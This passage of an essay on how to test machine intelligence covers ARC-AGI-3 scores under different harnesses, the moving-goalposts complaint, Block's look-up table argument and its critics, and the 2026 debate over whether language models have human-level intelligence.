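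In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Many reports compared the 99.9 with Sol's 7.8, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7.

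There is a case for each harness. The human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions they played under. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The choice made a large difference for Astra, whose Standard score fell as low as 17.5 per cent with less reasoning effort, while its Provider Adapter score never fell below 96.7 per cent.

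By Chollet's definition, the number of moves should matter more than the number of games won, because it shows how much experience a player needed. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure, but with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. However, the count starts with the first move of the game, so it leaves out everything Astra learned in training. Keeping the games secret prevents a developer from training a model on the answers, but not from giving it practice on similar games. To apply Chollet's formula properly, we would need to know how much of that practice Astra had.

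Astra also looks less efficient when we count money. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's cheapest run cost more than $17,000, so to match the human price per game it would have had to cover over 1,300 games, far more than ARC-AGI-3 has. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Whether Astra meets that definition depends partly on whether efficiency is measured in moves or in dollars.

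Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might later look back on Astra as the first AGI. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world.

Other companies soon caught up. As of late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. These scores probably come from the Provider Adapter, since GPT-6 has 99.95 in the same list. Some models that did well on the older puzzles still do badly on the newest ones. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on the first version, 81.7 on the second and 2.55 on the third.

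### Have the goalposts moved?

Enthusiasts for AI complain that sceptics change the criteria whenever a machine succeeds, and they can cite some examples. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that began in 1991, originally offered $100,000 for passing a two-player version of Turing's test. Temtsin and colleagues report that the organisers later required a robot body as well, partly because chatbots were making progress without showing any capacity for thought. When someone posted Jones and Bergen's first results on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *Large language models pass the Turing test*, one commenter would not call it a pass until a machine had succeeded under further conditions.

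If intelligence means passing the test, the complaint is correct. A new test then defines a new concept, as a new edition of an IQ test does for a strict operationalist. A machine that passed the old test is still intelligent in the old sense. So Anna can't use a harder exam to show that her system was never intelligent, and neither can Ben if he accepted her definition before the exam.

If passing a test is evidence of intelligence, examiners may have good reasons to change the test. Suppose Ben thinks that one in ten systems like Anna's is intelligent. He expects an intelligent system to pass nine times out of ten, and an unintelligent one to pass one time in twenty. Of 1,000 such systems, he would expect 90 intelligent ones and 45 unintelligent ones to pass. If Anna's system passes, he should therefore put the chance that it is intelligent at 67 per cent (90 out of 135). He then learns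 that the problems had leaked, and that unintelligent systems trained on them pass half the time. He should now expect 450 unintelligent systems to pass, so his estimate should fall to 17 per cent (90 out of 540). He is right to ask for new problems, even though he learned of the leak only after the system had passed.

It's different if his only reason for calling the test too easy is that a machine passed. He would then be assuming that machines aren't intelligent, so no machine could ever persuade him otherwise by passing a test. He might instead accept the test and say that he had always thought machine intelligence very unlikely. If he had started at 0.1 per cent, the original pass would have raised his estimate only to about 2 per cent. That position is consistent, but he should have told Anna beforehand that her exam couldn't change his mind.

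Sometimes a machine's pass does expose a flaw in the test. If ELIZA had regularly beaten the human players, Jones and Bergen would have blamed the interrogators. They would have been right, because anyone can read ELIZA's rules and see that it mostly turns people's remarks back into questions. What they already knew about ELIZA would have given them reason to distrust the test even if nobody had ever complained about machines.

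By this standard, the critics of Turing's test have a fair case. They can point to the small talk, the effect of the character and the fact that GPT-4.5 did not do much better than ELIZA without one. The remedy is harder questions, which Turing's rules already permit. However, he said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines, so using a panel of chatbot specialists would change the test. The Loebner organisers had a weaker case for requiring a body. Better questions might have exposed any tricks the chatbots were using, but a body is relevant only if thinking requires one, which is disputed.

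ARC Prize has a good answer to the complaint because it announced its plans early. ARC Prize (2025) said that future versions of its test would keep shrinking the gap between what is easy for people and what is easy for AI. When it launched the third version, it also said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. ARC Prize takes a failure to show that a system isn't yet AGI, and a pass to show only that the system has met one requirement. This is almost the opposite of Turing's view that a pass would be good evidence of intelligence and a failure would show little.

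However, a series of obstacles may never end. In 2024, Chollet suggested a stopping point, writing that we will know AGI is here once nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This rule is reasonable, though it depends on how hard people look for such tasks. ARC Prize now says it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and self-improvement. Most people have never made an important invention or redesigned their own minds. If the next version requires such things, failing it will no longer reveal a gap between AI and ordinary people, and the complaint about moving goalposts will be fair.

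### Terms that both sides could accept

Anna and Ben could avoid most of this by agreeing on terms before the exam. They would first have to write down what a pass or a failure would show, since people can read the same score as meeting a definition of intelligence, as evidence of intelligence, or as clearing one obstacle to it. If they choose evidence, Ben should say roughly how much a pass would raise his confidence, and Anna how much a failure would lower hers.

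They would also need to agree on the number of problems, how the examiners choose them and which people will take the exam for comparison. "Better than people" could mean scoring higher than the average tester, who scored perhaps 48 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, or solving every problem that at least one tester solved. The agreement should cover the instructions, the time limit, the system's memory and tools, and how much it may spend, because GPT-4.5 rose from 36 to 73 per cent with a different prompt and Astra from 62.7 to 99.9 with a different harness. Anna's developers should disclose what practice the system has had on similar problems.

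Someone with no stake in the result should score these tests. ARC Prize certifies scores on secret puzzles and has appointed a panel of academics to audit its procedures, which is more than most testers do. But it also takes sponsorship from AI companies whose models it tests, so the panel needs to be independent of the sponsors too.

Finally, they should agree on what would invalidate a result. A pass wouldn't count if the problems had leaked, and a failure might not count if the harness had deleted the system's reasoning. The same rules should apply to people, so if typing mistakes don't count as evidence of a human mind in a machine, they shouldn't count in a student either. If the examiners later write a better exam, they should give it a new name and let the old result stand. If Ben can't name any score that would raise his confidence, he and Anna disagree about something that no exam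 of this kind can settle.

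## The look-up table that would pass any conversation test

Ben might refuse to name such a score because he thinks a machine could pass every possible exam and still not be intelligent. In 1981 Block tried to prove this by describing such a machine. He first spent several pages improving the definition he wanted to refute, so that nobody could later rescue it by rewording it.

### From passing to being able to pass

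Block starts from the view that being intelligent means passing Turing's test. Replacing "passing" with "being disposed to pass" rules out flukes, but the definition still relies on a human judge. A strict judge might fail an intelligent machine because of its "machinish" style. A gullible one might pass something like ELIZA, a program that looks for keywords and responds to the one that ranks highest. If someone types that her father is afraid of everybody, "father" outranks "everybody", and ELIZA might ask what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father. The secretary of ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, once asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block considers it silly to make whether a machine thinks depend on how easily it can fool people.

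Asking the judges whether the machine is as intelligent as an average person would make the definition of intelligence circular. Block drops the judge and requires only that the replies be "sensible", whatever the other party types. He doubts that anyone could define "sensible" without using the idea of intelligence, but he lets his opponents assume they can.

Requiring a disposition to reply sensibly is still too strict a test of intelligence. A woman with total paralysis can't reply, and a prisoner who has decided to play the fool for the rest of his life will never reply sensibly, yet both may be highly intelligent. Philosophers had used similar cases against behaviourist definitions of pain and desire. Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "super-super-spartans" who feel pain but have no tendency to show it.

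Block's remedy is to replace the disposition with a capacity. Roughly, a disposition consists of conditionals such as "given this remark, she will give that reply". A capacity adds internal conditions, as in "given this remark, working muscles and a wish to cooperate, she will give that reply". The paralysed woman and the prisoner both have the capacity. But some internal conditions don't count. Block notes that surgeons might conceivably have given Jimmy Carter a womb, but the actual Carter doesn't have the capacity to bear children.

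The final definition identifies intelligence (strictly, conversational intelligence) with the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. It also seems to exclude pretenders. An actor can imitate pain without feeling any, but it's hard to see how anyone could imitate intelligence perfectly, on every topic, without being intelligent.

### The machine

Block's counterexample, which doesn't need an actor, starts with every series of sentences that two people could type in an hour. The number of these is finite because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. A large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which the second party always replies sensibly. (If the first party types "Let's see you talk nonsense", nonsense counts as sensible.) To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

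The machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up.

Suppose a language had only ten sentences, and each party spoke twice. Ten choices at each of four turns make 10,000 possible conversations. Block also describes a smaller version, a branching tree that stores only one reply to each remark the interrogator could make at each point. It needs 10 replies to cover her possible opening remarks, and another 10 after each of those to cover her second remark, for a total of 110.

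McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, credits John McCarthy with mentioning the idea of such a program in 1956 and Block with the first thorough analysis. McDermott adds that the machine would also need to store typing times, since Aunt Bertha, the person it imitates, would presumably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. Pruss (2024) argues that we can know without any experiment that a machine can pass. In Pruss's example, a typical person, Alice, wins Turing's game about half the time, so a machine that stored what she would say at every point should win as often as she does. If so, knowing only that some machine could pass gives us little evidence about whether machines can think.

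The look-up table machine satisfies the final definition because it could have replied sensibly to anything the interrogator might have typed, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If the interrogator mentions her brother's new trombone, the machine might reply with a good joke about his neighbours. It does this by matching the letters she typed to a stored string. A programmer thought of the joke, perhaps years earlier, and the machine has worked out nothing about trombones or neighbours.

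Block rejects the objection that programmers deserve the credit for whatever any computer does. If engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, it might make jokes that none of them had thought of. Those jokes would be the machine's own, though the engineers would deserve credit for building it, much as parents can take some credit for a clever child.

He also extends the example from typed conversation to behaviour in general. If a robot's eye produces pictures made of 100 × 100 dots, each black or white, there are 2^10,000 possible pictures, or about 10^3,010. That number is huge but finite, and so is the number of sequences of pictures the robot could receive in an hour, so programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for every sequence.

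### Martians and paper clips

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. If he is right about the machine, at least one kind of processing, simple retrieval from an enormous store, rules out intelligence, but it doesn't follow that intelligence requires processing like ours.

Block imagines Martians who learn our languages, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Human and Martian psychologists then discover that the two species think very differently, as if different engineers had designed them. One engineer might build a machine that reasons directly with English sentences, while another might have it first translate them into an artificial language, which simplifies the rules of reasoning but adds the work of translation. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny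 that the Martians are intelligent because of such differences. To reject Anna's system, Ben therefore has to show that its mechanism rules out intelligence, not merely that it doesn't work like a brain.

Block gives him little help with this. He says that the look-up table machine lacks "richness" of information processing, which may have something to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving, and he wishes he could say more. He compares his position to rejecting a definition of "life" because it implies that paper clips are alive, which we can do without having a better definition. This is a fair reply to the definition, but someone who can recognise that paper clips aren't alive may still not know whether viruses are.

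He also wavers over why the machine isn't intelligent. In the main text he emphasises that its intelligence belongs to the programmers. In a footnote he says that an identical machine created by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. The footnote seems to give the better reason, since the definition doesn't mention where the replies came from. But then the argument depends on our simply agreeing that such an elementary process can't be thought.

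### Whether Block has redefined the word

Anna may say that people have always judged intelligence by what others say and do, and that Block is inventing a new criterion. Block answers with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, plays the second grandmaster's reply on the first board, and continues this way. Spectators think Jones is a genius until they learn his method, which he found in a comic book. Block takes this to show that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that good performance can mislead.

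Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, compares Jones's trick to a known fraud in computer security, in which an impostor sends a verifier's challenges to the real person and passes back the answers. Both cases are good reasons to make sure that a candidate has no outside help. But Jones's trick is weak support for Block's argument. Jones would play badly if one of the grandmasters went home, so he never had the capacity to play well. He is like a two-way radio, which Block himself says emits sensible replies without having the capacity to make them. The look-up table machine does have that capacity, since it would still work if all its programmers died before the conversation started. Jones's trick shows that a run of good moves isn't enough for intelligence, which Anna's definition already allows for, but it leaves open whether a real capacity is enough.

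Block also borrows an idea from Putnam about words for natural kinds. Iron pyrites looks like gold, but prospectors who called it gold were wrong, because it isn't the same substance as most of what people call gold. If "intelligence" works like "gold", we could find out that something with all the usual signs of intelligence lacks it, without changing the word's meaning. The argument requires most intelligent beings to share some inner nature, and people who think "intelligence" is only a convenient summary won't grant that.

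Another critic might ask what Block would say if it turned out that people, too, only retrieved stored replies. Block compares this to asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. The atheist would have to admit that God existed, but that is no reason for him to give up atheism now. Block thinks psychologists already have overwhelming evidence that people don't work like his machine, and it's hard to disagree, since nobody could have stored a reply in a person's head to everything that person would hear.

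### Too large to build

Block takes up an old estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. He assumes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense, and he allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. The number of conversations is then

(10^15)^100 = 10^1,500

For comparison, astronomers estimate that the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. The tree version is smaller, because it needs only one reply to each remark. If the interrogator says 50 of the 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^50 = 10^750 different conversations, which is still far too many to store.

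McDermott makes a more careful estimate. He lets the interrogator type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, with a few invented ones and a little punctuation. This gives about 10^367 possible remarks per turn, and about 10^18,350 possible conversations over fifty turns. McDermott gives 10^17,500, apparently by a slip that doesn't affect his argument.

Block answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The definition "an unmarried man less than four metres tall" fits every bachelor who has ever lived, but it's wrong, because a bachelor who grew taller would still be a bachelor. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity must be inconceivable, but Block seems to have conceived of one.

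Block's answer works against defining intelligence as passing the test, but not against someone who claims only that whatever passes it in the actual world is intelligent. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, say that Turing needed to claim only this. Block considers a version of the claim in which a law of psychology links intelligence to sensible replies. He objects that his machine would break only laws of physics, such as limits on how much information fits into a given space. That may be so, but anyone judging what a pass shows in the actual world can rely on physics as well as psychology.

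Block then suggests that people might be able to build something like his machine after all. They could restrict conversation to Basic English, which has only 850 words. They could also aim only to match ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. For that, a fairly small tree combined with a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's might be enough. McDermott thinks many readers have concluded from such remarks that some simple trick will always be enough to pass the test.

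He illustrates such a trick with an interrogator who says his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. Block's machine needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A programmer could merge them by having the machine store the name and insert it when needed. This saves an enormous amount of space, but the machine now keeps track of a fact and uses it, which is a small step away from pure retrieval. If programmers added enough such devices to make the machine small enough to fit into the universe, it would be much less obvious that it had the intelligence of a toaster.

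### Longer conversations and limits on search

A table built for an hour-long test contains no replies for the sixty-first minute, so examiners could choose the length of the test at random, without telling the programmers. Block replies that for any length they choose, there is a possible machine with a table long enough. The examiners might then demand the capacity to pass a test of *every* length. No single table has that capacity, but people don't have it either, since none of us could last through a test of five hundred years.

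A defender of the definition can say that people would have this capacity if they had unlimited memory and never died or grew bored. Linguists often say something similar about our capacity to understand sentences of any length. Block accepts that some idealisation of this kind probably applies to people and not to his machine. But anyone who states it has to describe mechanisms for memory, language and motivation, and suppose that some of them improve while others stay the same, and is then no longer defining intelligence by behaviour.

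Block gives much the same answer to a proposal he attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett would count a machine as intelligent if it can reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the work by, say, ten. The proposal draws on the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had said that the task of intelligence is to prevent such an explosion. Dennett's condition excludes the look-up table machine, but it also means that two machines that give the same replies could differ in intelligence because of how they produce them. Block says that anyone who accepts the proposal has accepted psychologism.

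He is right by his own definition of psychologism, though Anna can reasonably call this a small concession, since someone could learn that a machine was larger than a galaxy without knowing anything else about how it worked.

Block also thinks the amendment is ambiguous. If a machine only has to postpone the explosion long enough to finish the conversation, some version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans may fail too, since for all anyone knows our brains also use methods that would become unmanageable on long enough problems.

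He sketches another machine that meets the condition. It works out what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. This takes an enormous amount of computation, but the second hour of conversation takes no more than the first. In 1981 Block thought such a machine was arguably unintelligent too, but Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that this went too far. That seems wise, because a machine that calculates everything happening in your brain has far more going on inside it than one that looks up sentences.

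### Critics who defend behaviour, or the table

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine isn't intelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He thinks the example supports a version of behaviourism, and cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

Defending this position requires finding a fault in the machine's behaviour. A single hour-long conversation may reveal none, since the programmers have checked every reply, but behaviour also includes what the machine does outside that conversation. It stops replying when its hour is over. It has no information about anything that happened after the programmers finished, unless they update it. The tree version also gives the same replies to anyone who makes the same remarks, so judges could catch it by comparing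 their conversations, as McDermott notes.

Block can answer some of these objections, since an intelligent castaway would also know nothing of recent events and programmers could always make a longer table. But each answer requires a new machine, and any given machine will eventually behave in some way that an intelligent being would not. Ben-Yami's position is strongest if we judge behaviour over an open-ended period, and it does little to support a definition based on a test of fixed length.

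McDermott goes further and questions whether the look-up table machine lacks intelligence. He first asks how the table could come to exist. It would be cheating if an actor typed Aunt Bertha's replies during the test, and still cheating if a crowd of actors recorded a reply to everything the judge might say next and the machine played back the right one. The actors could then work two turns ahead, then three, until they had recorded the whole hour in advance. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors, so he disqualifies any table made this way. Block could agree that the machine only passes on other people's intelligence, but it still has the capacity the definition requires, so the definition still counts it as intelligent.

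McDermott suggests deriving the table from a computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind. He assumes that cognitive scientists might one day build such a model and that it would have beliefs and memories if she does, though perhaps no conscious experience. Compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's code into instructions for a computer, often do some of a program's calculations in advance. If the code contains 60 × 60 × 24, a compiler may replace it with 86,400, so that the finished program never has to do the multiplication. McDermott proves that a long series of changes like this would turn the model into a table covering an hour's conversation. Its replies would stay the same at every stage. He finds no plausible point at which it would stop being intelligent, so he concludes that we can't simply dismiss the idea that the table is intelligent too.

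Small steps can add up to a large difference, as they do when a man goes bald, but there is also a more specific problem. To fill in the table, the compiler has to calculate how the model would react to every possible remark, which seems to amount to running the model on each one. If running the model is thinking, the thinking happens during compilation, and the table only stores the results. Similarly, the finished program that contains 86,400 hasn't multiplied anything, because the compiler did the multiplication. By McDermott's own reasoning about the actors, the judge would be talking to the model after a delay.

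McDermott is more convincing when he says that the tree of remarks and replies does not by itself reveal how a machine produces its replies. One could draw such a tree for any computer that talks for an hour, including one that reasons about every answer. Based on his estimate of the number of conversations, recording which point in the tree a conversation has reached takes only about 60,000 bits, or less than 8 kilobytes. Block's verdict depends on how the machine gets from one point to the next, so it applies to a machine that stores the replies and retrieves them, but not to every machine whose behaviour we could list in a table.

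### What a limit on storage adds

Shieber accepts that the look-up table machine is conceivable, and therefore that passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he thinks a pass can be extremely strong evidence of intelligence if the storage the machine needs doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block would object that examiners can't check this from the replies alone. Shieber argues that they can, given very weak assumptions about physics.

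His argument begins with sampling. If someone throws darts at random at a board and three-quarters of them land on red, then probably more than half the board is red, and the more darts she throws, the surer she can be. Suppose, likewise, that examiners pick *k* conversations at random from all possible ones, and that a machine replies sensibly in more than 75 per cent of them. If it could manage no more than half of all possible conversations, the probability of such a good result would be less than

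e^(−k/16)

That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations, and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. So the examiners can be confident that the machine would also have handled most of the conversations they never tried. A machine that relied only on memory would need stored replies for those too.

To find out how many that is, Shieber uses Claude Shannon's estimate that English text carries about one bit of information per character. Each additional character then roughly doubles the number of possible conversations, so a table that covers *n* characters needs about 2^n entries. Next he works out how much the universe could store. He allows one bit in every cube with sides of about 10^−35 metres, the scale below which physicists expect the attempt to store anything to create a black hole. This gives 10^105 bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could have affected us is no larger than about 10^79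 cubic metres, for a total of 10^184 bits. He rounds this up to 10^200 to be generous. The longest conversation that a table of this size could cover has about

log₂(10^200) ≈ 664 characters

Shieber puts the limit at 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could hold 10^1,200 bits, far more than he estimates, the limit would be only about 4,000 characters, or four minutes of talk. Letting the machine fail half the possible conversations extends the limit by only one character.

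Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, which would let a table of any size fit inside a head. Shieber replies that, according to current physics, the amount of information a region can hold depends on its surface area, whatever its matter is made of. This lowers his estimate of the universe's capacity to about 10^120 bits.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, also accounts for the time a machine needs to retrieve its replies. The machine can't use any part of the table so far away that light can't bring an answer back before the test ends. This lowers the limit based on the size of the universe, now 36.6 seconds, to about 27 seconds, and the limit no longer depends on the universe's size. An Earth-sized machine with the same storage density would last 25.2 seconds. With a more realistic density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre,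 a machine one mile in radius would last 5.6 seconds.

Shieber concludes that the objection from memorising machines is invalid. This is too strong as a reply to Block's original objection, which was to a definition of intelligence, because a machine can be conceivable even if the laws of physics rule it out. Shieber's argument is very persuasive when the test is used as evidence of intelligence, provided the examiners' questions are as varied as he assumes. But Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk. Suppose an interrogator sends only four messages, and each is one of the hundred most popular things to say at that point. A table would then need only about 100^4, or 100 million, replies to the last message, and a phone could store them. Real interrogators aren't quite that predictable, but the more they resemble one another, the smaller the table can be.

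Ruling out memorisation does not rule out other unintelligent mechanisms. Shieber says that he has answered Block's argument but has not proved that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence, and that another argument against the test might succeed.

### Anna's definition and Anna's exam

Anna can keep her definition if she is willing to call the look-up table machine intelligent. This position is coherent, and some definitions of machine intelligence seem to require it. Legg and Hutter's formula would give the highest possible score to a table containing the best action for every situation. Chollet's definition gives the opposite result, because a machine that starts with every answer it will need has nothing left to learn. But Chollet also considers what a system knew beforehand, so his definition isn't based on performance alone. If Anna agrees with Block that the machine isn't intelligent,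 she has to consider something besides performance too, or treat passing the test only as evidence of intelligence.

Anna's exam of 200 separate problems is weaker evidence than a conversation because it is much easier to memorise. If the examiners could have chosen each problem from a million alternatives, a table needs 200 million answers, which a computer can easily store. In a conversation where the right answer depends on everything said so far, the numbers of alternatives multiply. If each question is chosen from a million, a table indexed by the whole conversation would need 10^30 replies for the fifth question alone. That is more than Shieber's machine with a radius of one mile could hold, even at one bit per reply. Anna's examiners could take advantage of this by asking the system to apply one of its earlier answers to a new problem, then changing one of the assumptions and asking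 what follows.

Ben should ask some of the questions himself. Shieber points out that a transcript is poor evidence for anyone who wasn't involved, because a developer can arrange a demonstration around topics the machine handles well. If Ben asks unpredictable questions and the system answers them sensibly for several minutes, he can rule out a table of stored conversations. If he still wants to deny that the system is intelligent because of how it works, he will need to find some other mechanism that rules intelligence out.

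## Whether knowing the mechanism should change the verdict

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that nobody has to look inside a language model before calling it intelligent. Their short opinion piece, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), answers yes. (The other two are David Danks and Leon Bergen, who is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test experiments.) If they are right, Ben is wasting his time looking for a mechanism that rules intelligence out.

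### A case built on performance

They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". The system needs breadth, meaning abilities in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning good performance in those fields. They set no exact threshold for either. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that any such threshold would be arbitrary, but that we can recognise clear cases. For example, people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

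Since no single test is decisive, they sort the evidence into tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation, about what Turing's test requires. The second is gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to insist on the third, which hardly any human reaches.

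They defend this method by pointing out that we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We listen to them, watch them solve problems, and become more confident as the evidence builds up. In 1976, James Moor said much the same about Turing's test. Feser (2026) says in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that they present their view as an inference to the best explanation. For example, someone who sees wet streets, dripping trees and people folding umbrellas infers that it has rained, because rain explains all of it better than a burst pipe would.

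They mention Clara's doubts only briefly. They call the view that general intelligence doesn't exist, even in humans, coherent and interesting, but set it aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. The philosopher P. D. Magnus, in *Turing cycles*, thinks the problem is their question. He says the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as a thing in its own right, as Gould complained. Magnus sees human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of abilities, so he thinks the answer to their question is yes in one sense and no in another.

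People who define intelligence by performance could accept that it is just a collection of separate abilities. A penknife with twelve tools is more versatile than one with two, and we can say so without supposing that versatility is something separate from the tools. But if "intelligence" only summarizes what a system can do, it can't also be the best explanation of why the system can do it.

Szangolies, another critic, objects that they define intelligence by behaviour and then argue for it from evidence. If being intelligent just means doing the tasks, there seems to be nothing left to infer once a machine has done them. However, nobody has tested a model on almost all the tasks people can do. A swimming instructor might define a strong swimmer as someone who can swim a mile in the sea, and still treat forty lengths of a pool as evidence that a pupil is one. Their argument is consistent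 if they are likewise inferring from the tasks models have done to the ones nobody has tried, but they then have to explain why success should carry over.

Szangolies also complains that they call every mismatch between models and people "alien" intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Story gives an example in the discussion at Daily Nous. Their definition refers to tasks humans can do, some of which require a body. But they call it human-centred bias when critics mention bodies, and point out that we would credit an alien who spoke to us only by radio with intelligence. Story replies that such an alien might well be intelligent but would not fit their definition. Some allowance for differences is fair, since a blind person is no less intelligent for being unable to read a map by sight. But they should say beforehand which failures would count against a model, as Ben should say which scores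 would count in its favour.

### What we already know about other people

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour but says the inference has to use everything we know. When a woman explains a proof to us, we know that she has a human brain, that she grew up and went to school, and that she isn't reading the answer off a phone. We don't open her head because we already have good reason to think that what happens inside it is like what happens in ours, but we have no such knowledge about a computer.

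He compares this to judging fruit by its appearance. If one in 10,000 of a supermarket's apples is a perfect wax copy, a shopper who assumes that everything that looks like an apple is one will be right 99.99 per cent of the time. If a prop-maker has filled half the crates with wax apples, the same shopper, looking just as carefully, will be right half the time.

This answers the charge of bias, since it is reasonable to want more evidence in the second shop, but it doesn't show that the apple is wax. Maudlin goes further when another commenter asks whether very good results could persuade him that a machine with a very unhuman mechanism was intelligent. He says no, because a look-up table could produce the same output. He adds that language models prove an unintelligent system with good output can be much smaller than the universe. But they prove this only if they are unintelligent, which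 is the point in dispute. Block's imaginary machine shows that some mechanisms produce sensible replies without intelligence, but we still have to find out whether a language model uses one of them.

None of the four authors answered Maudlin there, but their comment suggests a possible reply. When critics say that AI models lack a model of the world, they reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Such prediction is another kind of performance, so they could say that a system that answers enough questions about hypothetical circumstances has given us the evidence Maudlin wants, whatever its history.

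In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we understand language models better than we understand the human mind. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, and our concept of intelligence comes from people. But engineers designed language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour well enough that we need not suppose they understand anything. On this view, to show that a machine was intelligent, we would need evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

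This standard seems too demanding. The voltages inside a calculator fully explain why it shows 12 when someone presses 7 + 5, but the calculator has still added. If neuroscientists could one day explain everything a woman said by describing her brain cells, she would still be intelligent. Vannacci might reply that people don't have to meet the standard because our concept of intelligence came from them, but that wouldn't explain why a complete account of how a machine works should count against calling it intelligent.

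Feser thinks we shouldn't weigh competing explanations when we already know the mechanism. When Penn and Teller make a card vanish, we don't ask whether real magic would explain it better, because we know they use sleight of hand. He says computers are likewise designed to imitate intelligence, and that because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, improving them only makes the imitation more convincing. He believes real intelligence involves forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

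The comparison works for magic because everyone agrees that sleight of hand isn't magic, but people disagree about which physical processes amount to thinking. A brain cell responds to chemicals and voltages, not to meanings, so Feser's argument would also show that brains only imitate intelligence, unless something besides the brain does the thinking. Feser, who has written a treatise called *Immortal Souls*, may accept that something else does, but Ben would need a separate argument for it.

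Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, raises the more practical worry that it is circular to build a system with the same tests we use to evaluate it. This is not a problem when the test checks the very thing we want. Engineers use flight tests both to design aircraft and to approve them, and an aircraft that passes can fly. Salvaggio allows something similar for computer code, which either runs or doesn't. But fluent legal prose is only a sign that the writer knows the law, and it becomes a less reliable sign if developers train a model to produce it.

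### How a language model adds

Vannacci's account of the mechanism leaves out what Ben most needs to know, which is how a model predicts the next token. Developers train it to do this, but that doesn't tell us how it does it, just as a teacher who rewards correct sums may not know whether a pupil counts on her fingers. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, think that people who rule out machine cognition because models are trained to predict the next token have misunderstood what optimisation can produce. Leon Bergen, who wrote the comment with three others, admits that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

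Researchers have begun to examine how trained models produce their answers. They look for groups of neurons (simple units whose activity is a number) that respond to some part of a question, then change a group's activity and see what happens to the answer.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) applies this method to sums such as 347 + 231. One group of neurons adds 7 and 1, another adds 4 and 3, and a third adds 3 and 2, which gives 578. When the researchers altered the activity of the group that adds the units, only the last digit of the answer changed. They found such groups in a wide range of models.

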